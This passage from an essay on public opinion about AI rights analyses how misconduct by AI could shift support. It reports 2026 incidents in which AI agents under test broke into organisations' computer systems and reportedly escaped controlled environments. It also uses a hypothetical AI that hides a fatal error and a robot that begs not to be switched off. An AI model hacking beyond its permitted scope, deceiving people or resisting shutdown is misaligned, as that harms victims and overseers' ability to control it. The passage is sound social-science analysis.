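Most people also seem to hold others besides the machine responsible. Lima and colleagues asked about everyone who might be liable under existing law, such as the manufacturer and the supervisor, and participants considered all of them responsible and deserving of punishment. The researchers suggest that a system of shared liability would match public opinion, but they leave open whether punishing the manufacturer would reduce people's desire to punish the machine.

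Even if an incident increased support for giving AI a legal status that lets it pay damages, support for AI citizenship might not follow, because an AI wouldn't need citizenship to pay them. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* distinguishes fictional personhood, which the law gives to companies for convenience, from the kind suited to beings with fundamental rights as full members of society. It reports little support among American judges for extending the fictional kind to AI, and describes a growing consensus that the real case for AI personhood concerns the other kind. Citizenship belongs with that other kind because it involves full membership in society.

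### How far support could fall

Sabotage lowered moral concern by about 0.25 standardised units for chatbot assistants and 0.45 for AIs in general. We can use these figures to roughly estimate how far support for AI rights might fall, but only by making the strong assumption that the whole effect carries over, which no evidence shows.

The calculation also assumes that people's attitudes follow a bell curve and that everyone above a certain point on it supports rights. If 38% support them, that point is about 0.31 standard deviations above the average. If everyone's attitude then falls by 0.25, the point is 0.56 above the new average, and 29% of people are still above it. The table applies the same method to both starting figures and also shows the result of a 0.44 rise, the effect of the most persuasive text in the survey of eleven rights.

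| Starting support | After a fall of 0.25 | After a fall of 0.45 | After a rise of 0.44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38%, legal rights for sentient AI | 29% | 22% | 55% |
| 11%, eventual rights or personhood for advanced AI | 7% | 5% | 22% |

The larger fall and the rise are almost the same size in standardised units, but the favorable text would add 11 points to the 11% figure, while the harmful story would remove only 6. This difference is a floor effect, because when support is already low, few people are just above the dividing line and a downward shift in everyone's attitude moves few of them across it. A newspaper could report the drop from 11% to 5% as a small change, even though more than half the supporters would be gone.

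The same shift would be easier to see on a scale with several answers, although people who already strongly disagree can't move any lower. Judging by the spread of answers in the survey of eleven rights, a fall of 0.25 standard deviations would take the average for a right to a nationality from −0.81 to about −1.1, and a fall of 0.45 would take it to about −1.4. If 40% of the sample already strongly disagreed, more than half of the rest would have to move down a step to produce even the smaller fall.

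The effect on support for citizenship is probably smaller than calculated. Moral concern is only one reason for supporting rights, and some of the 11% may hold views that one story won't change. If only half of the 0.45 effect carried over, the result would be close to the first column of falls. The calculation also leaves out fear, which could make the drop larger, and people's wish to have someone to sue, which could make it smaller.

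It is also uncertain whether opinion falls as easily as it rises. The 0.44 is the change in the same people's answers to questions about rights after they read a text written to make legal status for non-humans seem normal. The 0.25 and 0.45 are differences in moral concern between different people, measured after stories that didn't mention rights.

### An experiment that could settle the question

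The missing experiment would be fairly simple to run. Researchers could randomly assign people to four groups. The first would read about an AI that deliberately causes harm, the second about the same AI doing its job normally, and the third about a company that causes equally serious harm without using AI. The fourth would read nothing. Everyone would then answer the same questions about AI rights, including the right to a nationality, and only afterward say whom they blamed.

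The company story serves as a control, because any upsetting story might make people less generous. If support for AI citizenship fell just as much after people read about the company, the fall would have little to do with AI. *The AI Double Standard* included a partial check of this kind. Everyone in its second experiment rated both AIs and humans, so the researchers could test whether the sabotage had simply worsened participants' views of everyone. The main results held in that test, and also after accounting for how much participants liked the assistant. Before the new experiment, a separate group should rate the stories to confirm that the AI and the company seem equally bad.

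A study should ask participants about protection from cruelty, holding assets, being sued, voting and nationality, because each reason for a change in opinion predicts a different pattern of answers. Half the participants could answer about AI systems that exist now and half about sentient ones. Some could also be told that the company responsible had gone bankrupt. If people want legal status for AI so that victims can collect damages, support for letting an AI hold assets should be higher in that group.

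*Till I can get my satisfaction* calls for experiments that vary the level of harm, and for indirect tests of whether people would give assets to an AI or take them away. Varying the harm would be especially useful because a study with only one story can't show how much harm it takes to change opinion. A system that causes a death might affect support for citizenship very differently from one that delays an appointment.

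The experiment would need far more people than most earlier ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in support from 11% to 8%, researchers would need about 1,500 people in each group, or 6,000 in all. *The AI Double Standard* had about 180 people in each of its AI groups. In groups of that size, 11% is 20 people and 8% is 14, a difference that chance could easily produce.

Detecting a larger change requires fewer people. About 800 per group would be enough to detect a fall from 11% to 7%, and about 430 to detect one from 38% to 29%. A rating scale is more efficient than a yes-or-no question because it also records people who become more opposed without changing sides. About 250 people per group would be enough to detect a shift of 0.25 if answers had room to move, but nationality is already so unpopular that the true number would be higher.

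Researchers should also question the same people again later, as *The AI Double Standard* recommends, weeks or months after they read the story. Some would drop out, and if a fifth did, researchers would need to recruit about 1,875 people per group to have 1,500 left. If support for AI citizenship fell at first but recovered within a month, that would be weak evidence that an incident changes anyone's settled view.

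### Whether misconduct should count

People disagree about whether one harmful act is a good reason to oppose AI citizenship. A nurse born in Ohio who falsifies records and causes a patient's death may go to prison, but she remains an American citizen. Some governments can revoke citizenship for reasons such as terrorism, usually only if the person has another nationality, but not for ordinary crimes. If citizenship doesn't depend on good behavior, it seems unfair to hold AIs to a higher standard.

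However, a foreign nurse who did the same thing and then applied for American citizenship could well be refused. The United States requires applicants to show good moral character, normally over the previous five years, and Britain has a similar requirement. Surveys on AI citizenship are about admitting AIs, not expelling them, so the applicant seems the better comparison, in which case a harmful act would be relevant evidence.

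Supporters of AI citizenship could reply that most citizens never had to pass a test of character because they were born citizens. If an AI can suffer and a company in Ohio created it, they might compare it to a child born there. But states can give newborns citizenship without examining their conduct partly because newborns have none to examine, whereas an AI may be able to deceive a hospital on its first day. Whether people find it more convincing to compare the AI to a child or to an applicant for citizenship will depend on whether they mainly see it as a being that can suffer or as one responsible for its actions.

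The argument for considering conduct also applies more clearly to the AI that did the harm than to other AIs. It would be unjust for an immigration official to turn away one applicant because of another's crime. Copies of one model are a harder case. If 500 hospitals used the same system, an official might reasonably treat applications from the 500 copies as coming from one applicant with one record.

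Retraining makes even that record hard to interpret. A human applicant shows that she has changed by behaving well for years, while a company might change its system's behavior in a week and release it under a new name. It is unclear whether the new version should be held responsible for what the old one did. Ignoring the old record could let any developer erase an AI's past, but counting it could mean punishing a system that no longer has the fault.

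The answer also depends on which right is in question. Even murderers deserve protection from torture, and the law gives it to them. If an AI can suffer, its misconduct is an equally poor reason to let people be cruel to it. A record of deception seems more relevant to voting, which gives citizens power over others. If a survey combines these rights in a single score, a reasonable change of mind about voting could look like growing indifference to suffering.

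Public sympathy is an unreliable guide to which rights a wrongdoer should keep. *The AI Double Standard* describes four experiments in which 421 people withheld sympathy from immoral humans in need, even when the wrongdoing was unrelated to their suffering. Legal rights are valuable partly because they protect people others have stopped caring about. AIs have no such rights yet, so a loss of sympathy could affect whether they ever get them.

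*From Slaves to Synths?* argues that most legal systems could give AI legal personality but that none should do so yet. It warns that personality based on treating machines as if they were human would rest on an illusion. The same warning applies to refusing AI citizenship out of anger. If the hospital's system hid its error because of a programming fault, a reader who rejects AI citizens because "they lie to us" is also treating a machine as if it were human.

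## What polls recorded around the AI incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, Americans learned that AI systems being tested had broken into the computers of several real organisations. Pollsters asked about AI before and after the news, so their results are the closest real-world equivalent of the Ezal experiment. Overall opinion of AI seems to have changed little between March and October. This is only indirect evidence about AI citizenship, because the pollsters mostly asked about risk, regulation and AI companies.

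### What the public learned

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Agents are AI programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported on 26 August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

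OpenAI's rival Anthropic made a similar disclosure on 30 July. Three of its models had broken into three organisations during tests the company had set up wrongly, some as early as April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The direct victims in both cases were organisations, so readers had no individual to feel sorry for, like the patient in the hospital story.

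The September news was partly about what future AI systems might do, whereas the July disclosures were about what existing ones had done. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, a Reuters report, describes how an Anthropic researcher resigned because he feared that AI could wipe out humanity. Evan Hubinger, another scientist at the company, put the chance of this within a decade at more than 10%. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, then called for slower development of advanced AI, as did Elon Musk.

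### Polls from before the break-in

Some polls published after the break-in do not measure the reaction to it, because the interviews took place earlier. The Pew Research Center published reports on AI on 18 August and 16 September, but it interviewed people for both between 22 and 28 June, two weeks before the break-in. The first report, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026), found that about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI.

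The Annenberg Public Policy Center, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, interviewed 1,330 people in February and March and 1,320 in June and July, most of them the same people. The centre's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) divides the second wave into two halves, with 652 interviews from 16 to 28 June and 668 from 7 to 19 July. The attack happened during the second half, but interviews ended the day before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. The second wave is therefore a good measure of opinion just before the public knew.

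In the first wave, 41.9% of respondents expected AI to have a negative impact on the United States over the next ten years, compared with 39.5% in the second. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 7.2 points to a rise of 2.4, so opinion may not have changed.

Annenberg also compared the answers of the 1,241 people who took part both times. Among them, the share expecting a negative impact fell by 1.4 points, with an interval from −5.1 to 2.3. This interval is narrower because comparing people with themselves removes differences between samples. Although the average changed little, many people must have become more negative or more positive over the four months, because the correlation between their first and second answers was 0.64.

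Opinion on data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, changed much more. Opposition to building new ones nearby rose from 48.9% to 60.6%, far more than chance could easily explain. This rise happened before anyone knew about the agents, so the Hugging Face attack did not cause it. The noise and electricity use of data centres are more likely causes. If Annenberg had held its second wave in August, a newspaper could easily have attributed the rise to the attack.

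Opinion of AI was also negative, or getting worse, on other measures before July. In a YouGov (2026) poll on 9–11 May, 71% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Gallup (2026) found that the share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country rose from 73% in 2025 to 79% in 2026. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, points out that people who were more concerned than excited about AI outnumbered those who felt the opposite by about two to one in 2021, and by more than five to one in June 2026. A trend like this could make opinion worse in September than in March even if no AI had broken into anything.

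### The same questions after the break-in

A before-and-after comparison requires asking the same question twice, and few of the published polls repeated one. Quinnipiac University released two polls with the main title *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* in 2026, on 30 March and 30 September. Reuters and the polling company Ipsos have asked about AI's impact on society since March. CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* describes their poll that ended on 5 October, which also repeated two questions from August 2025.

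| Statement | Earlier poll | Later poll |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life (Quinnipiac) | 55%, March 2026 | 53%, September 2026 |
| AI is having a negative impact on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36%, August 2026 | 39%, September 2026 |
| AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind (Reuters/Ipsos, voters) | About the same, August 2025 | 62%, October 2026 |
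| The government should not use AI to choose military targets (Reuters/Ipsos, voters) | 49%, August 2025 | 57%, October 2026 |

Quinnipiac's is the best of these comparisons because its two polls were only six months apart, one before the break-in and one after. In March, Quinnipiac interviewed 1,397 people by telephone. If the September sample was about as large, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 6 points to a rise of about 2. The incidents are therefore unlikely to have made many more people expect harm from AI in their daily lives. They could still have changed opinion in other ways, since someone might think rogue agents threaten companies without expecting them to affect her own daily life.

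The Reuters/Ipsos figure rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, which was reported as the highest share since March, but chance could have produced the rise. The September poll had 1,277 respondents. In a simple random sample of that size, a result near 36% or 39% typically differs from the true figure by about 1.35 points (the standard error). If the August poll was about the same size, the standard error of the difference between the two polls is √(1.34² + 1.37²), or about 1.9 points, so a three-point rise is only about 1.6 standard errors. Even if opinion had not changed, two such polls would differ by at least three points about 12% of the time.

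Rounding adds to the uncertainty, because the gap between 36% and 39% could be anywhere from two to four points before rounding. Being the highest figure since March isn't strong evidence either. If Reuters/Ipsos had asked every month and opinion had never changed, the seventh result would still be the highest about one time in seven.

A larger problem is that both polls took place after the break-in. People could have read about Hugging Face and Anthropic by August, so the 36% would already include any immediate effect. The rise to 39%, if real, would reflect what happened between August and September. Comparing the August figure with those from June and early July would give a better estimate of the break-in's effect.

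The question about AI getting out of control is closest to what happened in July, but the result in October 2026 was roughly the same as in August 2025. One possible reason is that most voters already believed AI could get out of control, and a yes-or-no answer can't show whether the Hugging Face attack made them more certain. However, 38% of voters did not give that answer in October, so there were still many people whose views could have changed. The two polls were also 14 months apart, so agreement may have fallen during the first half of 2026 and then recovered after the incidents.

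Opposition to letting AI choose military targets grew by eight points. The October poll had a margin of error of two points, and if the earlier one had the same margin, the difference is well beyond what chance would explain. It still can't be attributed to the break-in, because people had more than a year of other news about AI and war between the polls. Reading about agents attacking the wrong computers might well make someone less willing to let one choose targets, but the pollsters didn't ask people for their reasons.

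### Figures that are easy to compare wrongly

In the Reuters/Ipsos poll of September, 39% said that AI was having a negative impact on society. In October, 57% of Americans said that AI was bad for society in an Ipsos poll for ABC News and The Washington Post, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Because the polls asked different questions, the difference between these figures does not by itself show that the public turned sharply against AI.

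Most of the 18-point difference probably comes from how people could answer. Half of the Reuters/Ipsos respondents were unsure or gave no answer, while nearly everyone in the October poll chose a side. The share calling AI good for society was also higher in October, at 42% compared with 11% in September. If the public had become more hostile in those three weeks, positive answers should have become less common.

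The figures on human extinction are also easy to misread. In a poll for The Argument, an American magazine, from 29 May to 3 June, 27% of registered voters said AI was likely to make humanity extinct (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). In mid-September, 37% of adults in a poll for Politico said that AI was almost certain to destroy humanity or that the risk was significant. In October, 33% of adults in the ABC News poll saw a high risk of extinction. Opinion may have risen and then partly fallen back, but "likely", "significant risk" and "high risk" mean different things, and the first poll included only voters.

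How pollsters recruit people can also affect the results, as the gap between the Ipsos and Prolific samples showed. Roser compared only surveys that choose people at random, such as those from Pew, Gallup, Annenberg and Quinnipiac, and excluded online panels that anyone can join. In an extreme example he gives, 20% of Americans under 30 in one such panel agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3% when Pew asked a randomly recruited panel the same question. YouGov uses a panel that people choose to join, so its May figure is not a reliable baseline for a later poll by Pew or Quinnipiac.

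### Misconduct and warnings in the same month

Even a clear change in opinion in September would be hard to attribute to the July incidents, because AI companies' calls for a slowdown were more recent and widely known. Politico polled people on 13–15 September, just after Amodei published an essay calling for slower development. Reuters/Ipsos interviewed people on 17–20 September, and 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown.

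YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* linked the growing concern to that week's warnings. That is plausible, but the incidents were still in the news. On the day Politico released its results, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) appeared alongside a story reporting that OpenAI's agents had probed Hugging Face for weaknesses two months before the main attack, so a reader could easily have seen both.

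The break-in may also have made the warnings more persuasive. In Politico's poll, about half of Americans thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction really believe it, and 26% thought they say it to make their products seem powerful. Someone who dismissed such warnings as marketing in June might have taken them more seriously after learning what the agents had done. The incidents would then have affected opinion in September indirectly, and their effect would be impossible to separate from that of the warnings.

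Politico's poll also covered Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada and France. Support for pausing AI development ranged from 45% to 51% across the six countries, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a report in Ukrainian. The American figure was 48%. American support was not unusual, which suggests that American politics was not the main reason for it. But people in all six countries could have heard about both the break-in and the warnings, so the comparison can't show which mattered more.

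In the United States, politics seems to affect who becomes worried. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%. President Trump has dismissed the warnings, and his supporters may have followed him. The gap had begun to open before the incidents. In Pew's June survey, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI.

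Whether people were reacting to misconduct or to warnings matters for AI citizenship. A warning that future AI could kill everyone may frighten people, but it isn't evidence that an AI has lied or broken into anything. Earlier survey research found only weak evidence that fear makes people exclude AIs from moral concern, whereas a story about deliberate sabotage clearly lowered that concern. If the warnings caused most of the worry in September, the polls provide little evidence of how people respond to misconduct.

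### Interviews just before and just after

A pollster could isolate the effect of an incident much better if the news broke in the middle of a survey. Suppose a newspaper reveals on the third evening of a six-day poll that an AI has hidden a fatal error. The pollster could then compare the people who answered before the report with those who answered after it. Other events have little time to change opinion in a few days, so a sudden difference between the two groups probably comes from the news.

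The October Reuters/Ipsos poll, which surveyed 4,506 people over six days, would have been large enough to compare opinion before and after an event. An event midway through would have left about 2,250 respondents on each side. With groups of that size, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a change of about four points in a result near 39%, or a fall in support for AI legal rights from 11% to about 8.5%.

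The main risk is that people who answer on the first day differ from those who answer on the last. Early respondents may be older or more interested in politics. Researchers can compare the two groups on age, education and party, and also on a question that the news should not affect. In the October poll, for example, 60% of voters said illegal immigration threatened American workers. If this figure also changed after a story about a dishonest AI, the two groups probably differed from the start.

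This method works best when the whole story comes out at once. The Hugging Face story came out in stages. The public heard about the attack on 16 July and about METR's count of the agents on 26 August. Someone interviewed on 18 July could have known about the attack without knowing who was responsible. Annenberg's interviews continued for three days after Hugging Face's disclosure, but comparing them with earlier interviews would mostly measure the reaction to an ordinary hacking story.

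The method also measures only the first few days, so researchers would need to interview the same people again later. Annenberg is well placed to do this, because 93% of the people in its first wave also took part in its second, which ended just before OpenAI traced the attack to its agents. A third wave with the same people could measure how each person's views changed across the incident, though it would also reflect the effect of the September warnings.

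### What the pollsters asked about

Pollsters in September and October mostly treated AI as a product that companies make and governments regulate. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders, and 86% wanted the companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. A respondent could give all three answers because she blames OpenAI's managers for the break-in, without having an opinion on whether the agents did wrong.

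Two other questions dealt more directly with the conduct of AI systems. Quinnipiac asked whether people were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous agents doing so, and 52% chose humans while 33% chose agents. Yet most people in a poll that CBS News published on 18 September worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people (*Will AI harm humans?*). The two results are compatible because Quinnipiac made people choose their greater concern, and those who worry about autonomous agents may worry even more about humans misusing AI.

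This greater concern about humans resembles how Joo's participants placed most of the responsibility on the programmer and the company. If people viewed the July break-in the same way, it would probably have damaged OpenAI's reputation more than that of AI systems in general.

The poll question closest to the incidents was about hacking. In the ABC News poll of October, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, while 65% saw a high risk of many job losses. People were already worried about digital security before July, although the news may have brought hacking to mind by October. When Annenberg asked about six areas in June and July, 69% expected a negative impact on privacy and data security, the worst result of the six, compared with 58% for jobs.

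None of these answers shows what people think an AI deserves, since a voter could want strict safety standards whether or not she would give a sentient AI legal protection. The most useful additional poll would repeat The Center Square's question about legal rights and personhood, which voters answered about five weeks before the break-in.

### The death in Tempe in 2018

An earlier incident shows that harm by a machine can coincide with a lasting change in opinion, at least on a question closely related to the harm. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A few months earlier, 63% of drivers surveyed by AAA, an American motoring organisation, had said they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car. In April 2018, the figure was 73%, according to AAA's *American Trust in Autonomous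 Vehicles Slips* (2018).

With about 1,000 people in each survey, a rise of ten points is nearly five standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Most of the rise lasted, and 71% were still afraid when AAA asked again in January 2019, ten months after the death. On Zaller and Feldman's theory, this suggests that the crash gave people a lasting reason to be afraid. Later news about self-driving cars may also have kept the danger in people's minds.

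The death in Tempe may not have caused the whole increase. Five days later, a Tesla using its driver-assistance system crashed in California, killing its driver, so people interviewed in April could have been reacting to either crash. The starting figure of 63% was also unusually low, since 78% had been afraid in early 2017. If it was partly a fluke or a brief spell of optimism, some of the rise was a return to normal.

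On a bell curve, the rise in fear of riding in a self-driving car from 63% to 73% is a shift of about 0.28 standard deviations. The same shift would lower support for AI rights from 11% to about 7%. The effect of one incident on support for AI citizenship is probably smaller, because views on citizenship are much less directly connected to a hacked company than fear of riding in a self-driving car is to a fatal crash.

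## What people and legislators do after an incident

Drivers who told AAA they were afraid of self-driving cars did not have to turn down a ride in one. Answering a survey has no consequences, but giving up a useful product or passing a law does. People may therefore act differently from how they answer, for example by avoiding a system they say they trust or protecting a machine they say has no rights.

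### Giving up on an algorithm that makes mistakes

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five studies with 2,367 participants, paying them for accurate forecasts and letting them choose which forecasts would count. In the first study, 361 people at a University of Pennsylvania laboratory played business school admissions officers. They read facts about past applicants, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how well each had done compared with classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts.

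The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups went through 15 practice cases. One saw how accurate the model was, one saw how accurate their own forecasts were, and one saw both. The fourth group had no practice. Everyone then chose whether to be paid based on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students, at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

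People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, although it was more accurate than they were. In the ten paid rounds, the model's forecasts were off by 22 percentiles on average, compared with 27 for people's own forecasts. Seeing their own mistakes during practice did not make people significantly less likely to choose their own forecasts.

Across the five studies, 741 people saw the practice results of both the model and a human, and the model did better in 610 of those cases. Even people who saw the model do better usually chose it less often than people who had never seen it perform. The exception was a study of 410 people who predicted air passenger numbers, where chance could explain the difference. A repeat of that study with 1,036 people did find the effect, though it was fairly weak. The correlation between seeing both sets of results and rejecting the model,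 calculated from the published test statistics, was about 0.38 in the admissions study and 0.15 in the larger passenger study.

Participants' confidence ratings did not match their choices. In the admissions study, those who had seen both sets of results rated their confidence in the model at 2.63 out of 5 and in themselves at 2.66. Yet across the studies, most people who had seen the model perform bet on the human. The near tie is surprising because participants gave the ratings after choosing, when they had some reason to rate the human higher to justify their choice. A pollster who asked only about confidence would have missed much of the effect.

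These results may not apply to people who rely on a chatbot at work. Participants in the first study would have earned only about 40 cents more on average by choosing the model, so rejecting it cost them little. The model's errors also involved no deception. People who learn that an AI deliberately hid its mistakes might react more strongly, but these experiments can't show that.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) conclude in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. They base this on three further studies in which people could earn money by forecasting. This resembles the finding that one government algorithm's failure stopped counting more heavily against others when a person made the final decision. Their conclusion also suggests that the 77% of voters who want AI to remain a tool under human control could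 keep using it after an incident if they felt in control.

### What the number of users can't show

A company's total number of users is a poor measure of how people reacted to an incident. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot when a newspaper reveals that the chatbot has been hiding its errors. Three million stop using it in disgust. In the same month, five million start using it because their employers have bought subscriptions. The total rises to 102 million, and a journalist who looks only at that figure might conclude that people didn't react to the incident.

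Other measures of use have similar problems. Requests can grow because existing customers run more automated agents, and revenue can grow because the company raises its prices. Some customers may be angry but stay because they have no good alternative or because their boss makes the decision.

Even people who stop using a company's AI after an incident may not be rejecting AI in general. A ChatGPT user who switched to Anthropic's Claude after the July break-in would have been punishing OpenAI while still trusting AI. Anthropic disclosed similar break-ins on 30 July.

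A company could learn more by following the same accounts over time and asking their owners what they had heard about the incident. This still wouldn't show what the owners think about AI's moral standing or citizenship. Someone can use an AI every day whether or not she thinks it deserves rights, just as many people eat meat and want the law to protect animals from cruelty.

### Machines that people hesitate to switch off

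Some people treat a machine as if its wishes matter when it is in front of them. In an experiment that Horstmann and colleagues reported in 2018, 85 people did tasks with a small humanoid robot and could then switch it off. The robot begged 43 of them not to and said it was afraid of the dark. Thirteen of those 43 left it on, and a common reason they gave was that the robot had asked them to.

Leaving a robot on is weak evidence that someone thinks it has rights. Participants lost nothing by doing so, and some said they were worried about doing something wrong, which could have meant spoiling the experiment. Thirty people switched the robot off despite its pleas. But the experiment shows that a machine's objection can affect what people do, even though most survey respondents oppose a right to life for robots.

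People might find it easier to switch off a robot that has harmed someone. In 2007, Bartneck and colleagues found that people hesitated longer before switching off an agreeable robot than a disagreeable one, but no robot in the experiment had hurt anyone. Researchers could test the effect of harm by having a robot deliberately ruin a participant's work and then beg to stay on.

Attachment to chatbots can be much stronger, because people may talk to them for months. Some users of the companion app Replika have said they felt guilty about causing their chatbot's "death" by deleting the app. When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model with GPT-5 in August 2025, many ChatGPT users protested, and some said they had lost a friend. OpenAI soon restored the older model for paying subscribers.

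These protests are also ambiguous. Someone who demands the return of a chatbot may be concerned for its welfare, or may miss its company or writing style. Viewers who complain when a television channel cancels their favorite series don't think the series has been wronged. Researchers could distinguish these motives by asking users whether they would want the company to keep the model running even if they could never talk to it again.

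A person's reaction to one machine can differ from her opinion of machines in general because the two situations give her different things to think about. A question about AI citizenship is about a category, and might make her think of science fiction or Sophia. The objecting robot is a particular machine with a voice and a request. An incident adds a victim and usually a company. The woman who read about the hospital could, without contradicting herself, reject AI citizenship in an interview, support the family's lawsuit against the hospital, and say goodnight to her own chatbot on the same day.

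### Why states began to deny AI personhood

American legislators were voting against AI personhood four years before the Hugging Face attack, though at first they were mostly concerned with rivers and animals. The Idaho House passed its ban two days after the bill was introduced on 1 March 2022, according to the Idaho Legislature's *House Bill 720* (2022) and LegiScan's *ID H0720* (2022). The House vote was 50 to 17, and the Senate then passed the bill 30 to 5. The law, reproduced in Idaho Pressbooks' *Idaho Legislation*, denies personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements", but exempts companies and other organisations that were already legal persons.

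Tammy Nichols, a Republican who presented a bill of this kind to an Idaho House committee, said that some groups were seeking personhood for non-humans to limit access to natural resources. She mentioned AI only to say that children shouldn't be "inferior to artificial intelligences", according to East Idaho News' *Bill would bar Idaho's lands and animals from 'personhood'*. She gave no example of an AI causing harm.

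Utah's law has a similar origin. Its sponsor, Walt Brooks, talked about a Brazilian town that had used legal personhood to protect a river and an attempt to free an elephant from a New York zoo, according to KSL's *Utah passes new bill to define personhood amid environmentalist pushback*. The law, *Legal personhood restricted* (Utah Legislature, 2024), took effect on 1 May 2024 and bars government bodies from granting or recognising personhood for eleven categories, including AI, land, weather and plants.

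Other states copied the list. *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) notes that bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri contain the same eleven categories. The Washington bill came three months after voters in Everett gave legal rights to the Snohomish River. These legislators linked AI with rivers, as the most persuasive text in the survey of eleven rights did, but they wanted to prevent both from having legal rights.

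Later sponsors were more interested in AI itself. The table shows the reasons that sponsors in six states gave in public.

| State | Progress | Sponsor's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Law since 2022 | Access to natural resources, and the status of children |
| Utah | Law since 2024 | Legal campaigns for animals and rivers |
| Ohio | Introduced in 2025 | Human responsibility, religion and AI marriage |
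| Oklahoma | Passed the House in March 2026 | Companies that blame AI for accidents, AI marriage and claims of sentience |
| Tennessee | Law since April 2026 | AI chief executives, chatbots on ballots and deaths linked to AI companions |
| Kentucky | Proposed in September 2026 | Criminals who blame AI |

Tennessee comes closest to having a law that followed harm by AI. The law excludes AI, software, hardware and machines from the meaning of "person" in the state's code. The legislature passed it by 93 votes to 2 in one chamber and 26 to 6 in the other. The sponsors argued for the bill in a January press release, Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026). The bill-tracking site FastDemocracy dates the bill's introduction to February 2025, so the press release doesn't necessarily show why the sponsors wrote it.

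In Oklahoma, Cody Maynard wanted to make sure companies "can't shift off any accidents onto the AI", as he explained in Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. He compared AI to a hammer, which also has no rights. Someone who thinks of AI this way has no reason to be angry with it after an accident. Maynard's bill passed the House 94 to 2 and had cleared a Senate committee by 20 April 2026, according to JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026).

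None of these bills was a vote on AI citizenship. Citizenship is a matter of federal law, so a state can't make an AI a US citizen or stop Congress from doing so. The bills are still relevant because legislators who won't let an AI own property are unlikely to want it to vote.

### The Ohio bill in detail

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* (2025) closely ties the denial of AI personhood to human liability. The bill would treat every AI system as nonsentient under the law. An AI could not marry, own property, run a company or be liable for anything. Its owner or user would be responsible for any harm it caused, and its developer or manufacturer could be liable if a design defect caused the harm.

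If this bill had been in force when the hospital's system hid its error, the patient's family could have sued the hospital but not the system itself. They could also have sued the software firm if they could show that the system was defective. The owner or developer would have had to notify the authorities after a death or serious injury. The bill also lets victims pursue a parent company that deliberately left a subsidiary without enough money to pay them. Critics of electronic personhood in Europe feared this kind of evasion.

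The Ohio bill is less clear about developers than about AI. Its sponsor, Thad Claggett, said that nobody would blame software companies for other people's misuse of their products (Evans, 2025, *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood*). But the bill's definition of "owner" includes anyone who creates an AI system, so a court could perhaps hold a developer responsible as an owner even if the system had no defect. TechNet, a trade group whose members include leading AI firms, called the liability rules an existential risk for developers. The Alliance for Secure AI supported the rules because they would stop a company from blaming its "AI agent".

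Claggett also had a religious reason for the bill. He believes that humans are made in the image of God and that no machine could be, however capable. He would therefore deny personhood even to an AI that had always behaved well, so misconduct can't be his main reason for denying it.

According to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* (2025), the bill's three hearings took place between 21 October and 13 November 2025, so nobody at them could have been responding to the 2026 incidents.

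### What lawmakers asked for after the break-in

The incidents of 2026 led to new proposals, but most were about controlling companies. In September, ten US House members from both parties urged House leaders to speed up bills on AI oversight. They cited agents that had escaped from controlled environments, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

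Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further on 23 September. Their bill would permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines partly as AI that exceeds human cognitive ability. It would also pause development of the most advanced systems until a new federal department writes safety rules, after which developers would need approval to deploy them. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that violations could carry prison sentences of up to 20 years. Organisations could face what the bill calls a "corporate death penalty".

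The bill has little chance in a Republican Congress. Sanders was responding partly to misconduct, but he was also worried about future systems acting outside human control. Besides the break-in, that month's warnings from the heads of AI companies may have influenced him.

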